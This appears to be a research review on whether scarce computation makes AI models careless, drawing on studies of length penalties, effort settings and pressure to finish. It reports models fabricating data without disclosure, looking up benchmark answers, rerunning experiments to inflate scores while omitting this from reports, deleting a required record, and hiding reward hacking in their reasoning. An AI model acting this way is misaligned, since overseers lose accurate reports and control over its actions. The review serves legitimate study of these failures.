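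In experiments by Anchuri and colleagues, the check never missed a substitute that behaved very differently from the promised model. If the customer paid only for answers that passed, a seller would earn nothing from using such a substitute. The formal guarantee covers only sellers that run another model with substantially different outputs. It doesn't cover a quantized copy with nearly identical outputs, or a seller that makes up intermediate values to support a false answer. The paper leaves the second case open for language models.

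They also describe a protocol for two competing sellers, which settles disagreements much as Kong and colleagues' mechanism does. The protocol assumes that at least one seller has computed the answer honestly, but under throughput pressure both may return the same careless answer.

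## What happens to models when computation is made scarce?

A model penalized for each token it generates can shorten its output by cutting repetition, which doesn't hurt accuracy, or by cutting reasoning it needed to get the answer right. A length penalty rewards both, so an experiment has to report accuracy alongside length to tell them apart. It also helps to report easy and hard problems separately, because a model can look efficient on average while stopping too early on the problems that need the most reasoning.

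### A flat price per token

In a simple test, *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used GRPO to further train Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that already wrote short worked solutions to arithmetic problems. A correct answer added 1 to the reward, and every token subtracted 0.005. The table compares the model before and after 50 steps of this training.

| Test | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Share of tokens kept | Share of accuracy kept |
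|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 41.3 → 17.7 | 97.8% → 83.9% | 43% | 86% |
| SVAMP | 40.1 → 16.6 | 64.3% → 54.3% | 41% | 84% |
| GSM8K | 78.4 → 29.4 | 53.9% → 35.6% | 38% | 66% |
| GSM-Hard | 97.3 → 39.5 | 15.3% → 8.1% | 41% | 53% |

All four tests consist of word problems. GSM-Hard uses the school problems from GSM8K with much larger numbers. The model shortened its answers by about the same proportion on every test, but it lost a seventh of its correct answers on the easiest and nearly half on the hardest.

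On every test, the training reduced the model's token use proportionally more than its accuracy, so with shorter answers the model would get more questions right under a fixed token budget. On GSM8K, it produced about seven correct answers per thousand tokens before the training and twelve after it.

By the reward formula, which includes the token penalty, the shorter answers also scored higher, averaging 0.209 on GSM8K after training, up from 0.147 before. The longer answers would have scored higher if the reward for a correct answer had been above about 1.34, with the same penalty per token. On GSM-Hard, that threshold was about 4. A fixed penalty per token therefore discourages effort most on hard problems, where each extra token adds less to the chance of success.

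This model had little repetition to cut, since 78 tokens is already short for a problem with several steps. Models that write thousands of tokens have more to cut. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen-4B with its written reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on raises accuracy from 53.0 to 77.1 percent and average token use from 1,943 to 8,728.

A million tokens therefore produce 115 answers with reasoning, 26 of them wrong, or 515 without it, 242 of them wrong. Switching reasoning off triples the number of correct answers and multiplies the number of wrong ones by nine. The paper suggests that many of the extra tokens are redundant exploration. If so, a model could learn to drop them and keep its accuracy.

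### Where shorter reasoning hurts

Later methods try to make that kind of cut. *APR* (2026) sorts the methods before it by how they set the target length. Arora and Zanette's method (2025) compares each answer's length with that of other attempts at the same problem, while Aggarwal and Welleck's (2025) uses a fixed cutoff. *APR* warns that methods that act on the length of a whole answer can't distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones.

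One remedy is to reduce the penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the problem's solve rate, raised to a fixed power. If that power is 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves one time in eight receives an eighth of the full penalty. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method in *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) makes reasoning much shorter on easy problems with no loss of accuracy, and longer on hard problems with a gain in accuracy.

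The training method in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) led one family of models to use more computation rather than less. The method changes how much credit each token gets, and as a side effect the models' answers averaged 3,275 tokens instead of 1,208. The researchers sorted the test problems by how often a model with ordinary GRPO training solved them. Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points on problems that the ordinary model solved some of the time and by about 2 points on those it never solved. It barely changed on problems that the ordinary model solved more than three quarters of the time.

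One would expect this pattern if extra thought helps mainly when the answer is within reach but not certain. The paper can't show how much of the gain comes from length, because the method also changed the credit.

There is also good evidence that long reasoning often achieves nothing. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers to each problem and found that longer answers were less often right, even among answers to the same problem. It then cut answers off at various points and had the model finish them repeatedly, to see how its chance of success changed. In most wrong answers, that chance dropped sharply within the first fifth of the text.

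So a long answer may be the result of a bad start. A limit on length may lose fewer correct answers than expected, since many of the answers it cuts off would have been wrong anyway. But the correlation doesn't mean that stopping a model earlier would make it right more often.

### What happens to the checking

Models trained to give shorter answers check their work much less, as we would expect if scarce computation makes them careless. *RoRecomp* (2025) used a language model to sort each step of an answer into understanding the problem, solving it, or verifying the solution. After training for shorter answers, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 88.6 percent fewer verification steps, a larger drop than in either of the other two categories.

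The paper concludes that most of this checking was redundant, because performance held up, which is reasonable for the benchmarks involved. But a check that catches one error in fifty adds at most two points to an average score. That gain is easy to overlook on a small test, and a customer with a single important problem might still want the check. The result also depended on the method. With one component removed, accuracy fell sharply after 80 training steps and ended 6 percent lower than with the full method.

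Models can also stop writing out their reasoning when there is no penalty for using tokens. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained on a single example that gave a high reward to bare final answers. The average answer shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 within 58 steps, and accuracy then fell on a range of mathematics tests. The paper attributes the collapse to the faulty reward.

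*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar collapse on labeling tasks where the right label is partly a matter of opinion. After about 70 training steps, the model stopped reasoning and guessed the label directly, since guessing earned at least as much reward. In mathematics, successful training usually makes answers both longer and more accurate, but here the researchers had to change the reward to keep the model reasoning.

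Guessing scored as well as thinking, so training reinforced guessing. A careless prover would behave the same way, but for a different reason, because the model had no computation budget to conserve.

### Turning the effort down

Many commercial models have an effort setting that controls how much they think. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on four benchmarks, varying only this setting and keeping the tasks, prompts and surrounding software the same. Two of the benchmarks involve long computer tasks. The model works through a command line in Terminal-Bench and repairs real software in SWE-Bench Pro.

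On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models wrote more verification steps at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. This held for tasks they passed at both settings and for tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 went from 6.6 verification steps to 12.3 on the tasks it passed at both settings. Models therefore skip checks at low effort, but on these tasks the extra checks did not change whether the model passed.

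Extra checking can accompany a worse result. In one task, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, had to remove sensitive material from a software project. Its lower-effort attempt passed. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record the task required it to keep.

Much of the extra effort was wasted. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at its "high" setting and 73 at the next setting up. The drop may be due to chance, because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting.

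Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it took more actions in place of reasoning. With reasoning off, it made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was more than four times as high.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more at higher effort, which is the hardest finding to explain by costly computation. The original SWE-Bench Pro left the official repair in each project's history, where an agent could find it. The model read that repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 percent at very high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. At very high effort, the model still tried to look up answers online on 68.2 percent of tasks, compared with 9.1 percent at low effort, and it solved 59.1 percent of the tasks instead of 77.3 percent.

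A careless prover takes shortcuts to save computation, so its shortcuts should become rarer as computation becomes plentiful. But searching for the official repair is a shortcut that takes effort, and it became more common. An experiment that makes computation scarce and counts all shortcuts together could therefore miss a real increase in careless work, because a fall in searching would hide it.

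Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and moving up only after an answer fails a check. This approach solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. It requires a reliable way to check the answer, which the verifier in a rational proof usually lacks.

An effort setting also only approximates scarcity, because the model follows an instruction whose meaning its developer fixed during training and gains nothing by finishing sooner.

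### Pressure to finish

There is little direct evidence about agents facing deadlines or long lists of tasks. The closest experiment concerns pressure to complete a job. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents scientific work without the data they need. The standard prompt discourages the agent from stopping, giving up or reporting failure. *SciIntegrity-Bench* also tests the same task without those instructions.

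The agents made up data about as often under pressure as without it. In the first round, they did so in 12 of 21 combinations of model and scenario with each prompt. But they failed to disclose it much more often under pressure. Over three rounds of 21 runs with each prompt, they fabricated data without disclosing it in 13 runs (20.6 percent) under pressure and in 2 (3.2 percent) without it.

Agents report work they haven't done, and an instruction to finish makes them much more likely to hide it. But the instruction didn't limit computation, and many agents fabricated data even when the prompt left them free to stop. The paper attributes this fabrication to a built-in preference for completing tasks.

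Promising models a reward in the prompt doesn't seem to affect their performance. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. In some versions, the prompt offered money for each correct answer, but this had no detectable effect.

One task was to count the zeros in a grid of 150 digits, which is almost the counting problem from the theory. The models were right 27.2 percent of the time on average, and the best was right 85 percent of the time. Every answer had to fit within 2,048 tokens and two minutes, but these limits were the same in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how they affected accuracy. Belotti and colleagues attribute the low score to known weaknesses of language models at counting.

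A model that ignores an offer of money may still respond to a penalty on computation that its developer builds into training, because training changes the model itself. Experiments that only put a price or a deadline in the prompt therefore can't settle how models respond to throughput pressure.

### Careless work with computation to spare

Current models produce careless work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

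This gap may be related to the price of tokens. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens on a standard set of tests, almost four times the median. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by contrast, promises better results with fewer output tokens, so that customers can get more done within their usage limits.

But the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than the length of their answers. An earlier round of the same project also weakens the connection. In that round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6.2's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also averaged 65 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 did no worse than Astra while using fewer tokens.

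Epoch's findings don't link the reliance on first attempts to the price of computation. Hong's results suggest another explanation, that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that overrates its first draft has no reason to write a second one, even if tokens are free. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, offers a different explanation, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

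In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Taking a second look at the empty answers would have required very little computation, so this error is hard to explain as an attempt to save computation.

Epoch has also watched models take shortcuts when they had plenty of computation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training method. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them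 only in passing, and Sol's left out its own reruns entirely.

The transcripts show that both models recognized the reruns would falsely inflate their results. Here the shortcut used computation, so a lower price for processor time would have made it easier to take.

### Shortcuts that models stop mentioning

Several of these experiments rely on what a model writes about its own work, which training can distort. In a small training run, for example, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

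During training, words connected with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Features of its solutions that usually go with cheating became 26 percent more frequent, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

As a rough estimate, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the suspicious features, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

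Google also compared a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused its silence about cheating in the other run. However, this evidence comes from one small run that contributed to no released model.

The penalty in Google's run was unrelated to how much computation the model used. A length penalty, by contrast, applies to every token of reasoning, including tokens that disclose a shortcut. It might also make such disclosures rarer, but this run didn't test that.

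A penalty can also make a model's written reasoning misleading without targeting that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to exploit flaws in their graders across a range of training settings. When the researchers added a common penalty for departing from the model's original behavior, the model still exploited the grader, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

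*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) has a language model read an agent's reasoning and look for signs of rationalization, such as a remark that time is short or an argument that the goal justifies breaking a rule. Such a score could fall because the agent became more careful or because it stopped writing down such reasoning.

### Separating the causes

Researchers could test whether scarce computation causes carelessness by training copies of one model on the same tasks with the same grader. Some copies would have no penalty for using tokens, and others would have a small or large one. Another group would have no penalty but a fixed number of tokens for a whole queue of problems, and the length of the queue would vary.

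Changing the size of the reward would be the most informative test. Reward size should matter when the model is penalized for the tokens it uses on one problem at a time, but not when a long queue of problems shares a fixed token budget. The table shows the full pattern, which is an inference from the theory and not a published result.

| Change to the training | If saving tokens causes the carelessness | If something else causes it |
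|---|---|---|
| Tokens become free | Less careless work | About the same |
| Correct answers earn more, one problem at a time | Less careless work | About the same |
| More problems share the same token budget | More careless work | About the same |
| Correct answers earn more, with a shared budget and a long queue | About the same | About the same |

The researchers would have to judge carelessness by what the model did. They could use tests the training grader never applied, and compare the checks the model reported with those it ran. They would also have to count shortcuts that save computation separately from those that use it, such as searching for a published answer.

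No published experiment seems to have done all this. Sun and colleagues come closest, because they held the tasks and graders fixed and recorded behavior as well as scores, but they varied an effort setting in finished models. Two other projects have similar designs. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) changes the effort setting of a single model to find out what a buyer gets for the money. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) runs two open models from OpenAI at three effort levels with everything else fixed, and compares the length of their reasoning with the effort people need for the same problems.

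In the experiment with the small Llama model, the developers penalized token use during training, but they compared the result with the model before training, not with a copy trained equally long without the penalty. DeepSeek trains effort levels by giving each its own token penalty, so it already has one model that has learned to work under many penalties. The published accuracy figures don't show whether that model skips tests or reports work it hasn't done at lower effort levels, but someone with access to it could count how often it does each.

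The queue half of the experiment could start from the training that Yang and colleagues use, in which three problems share one token limit. Researchers could keep the limit fixed and raise the number of problems from one to thirty. Laboratories that tune length penalties probably train at several penalty strengths, so some may already have the data for the other half.
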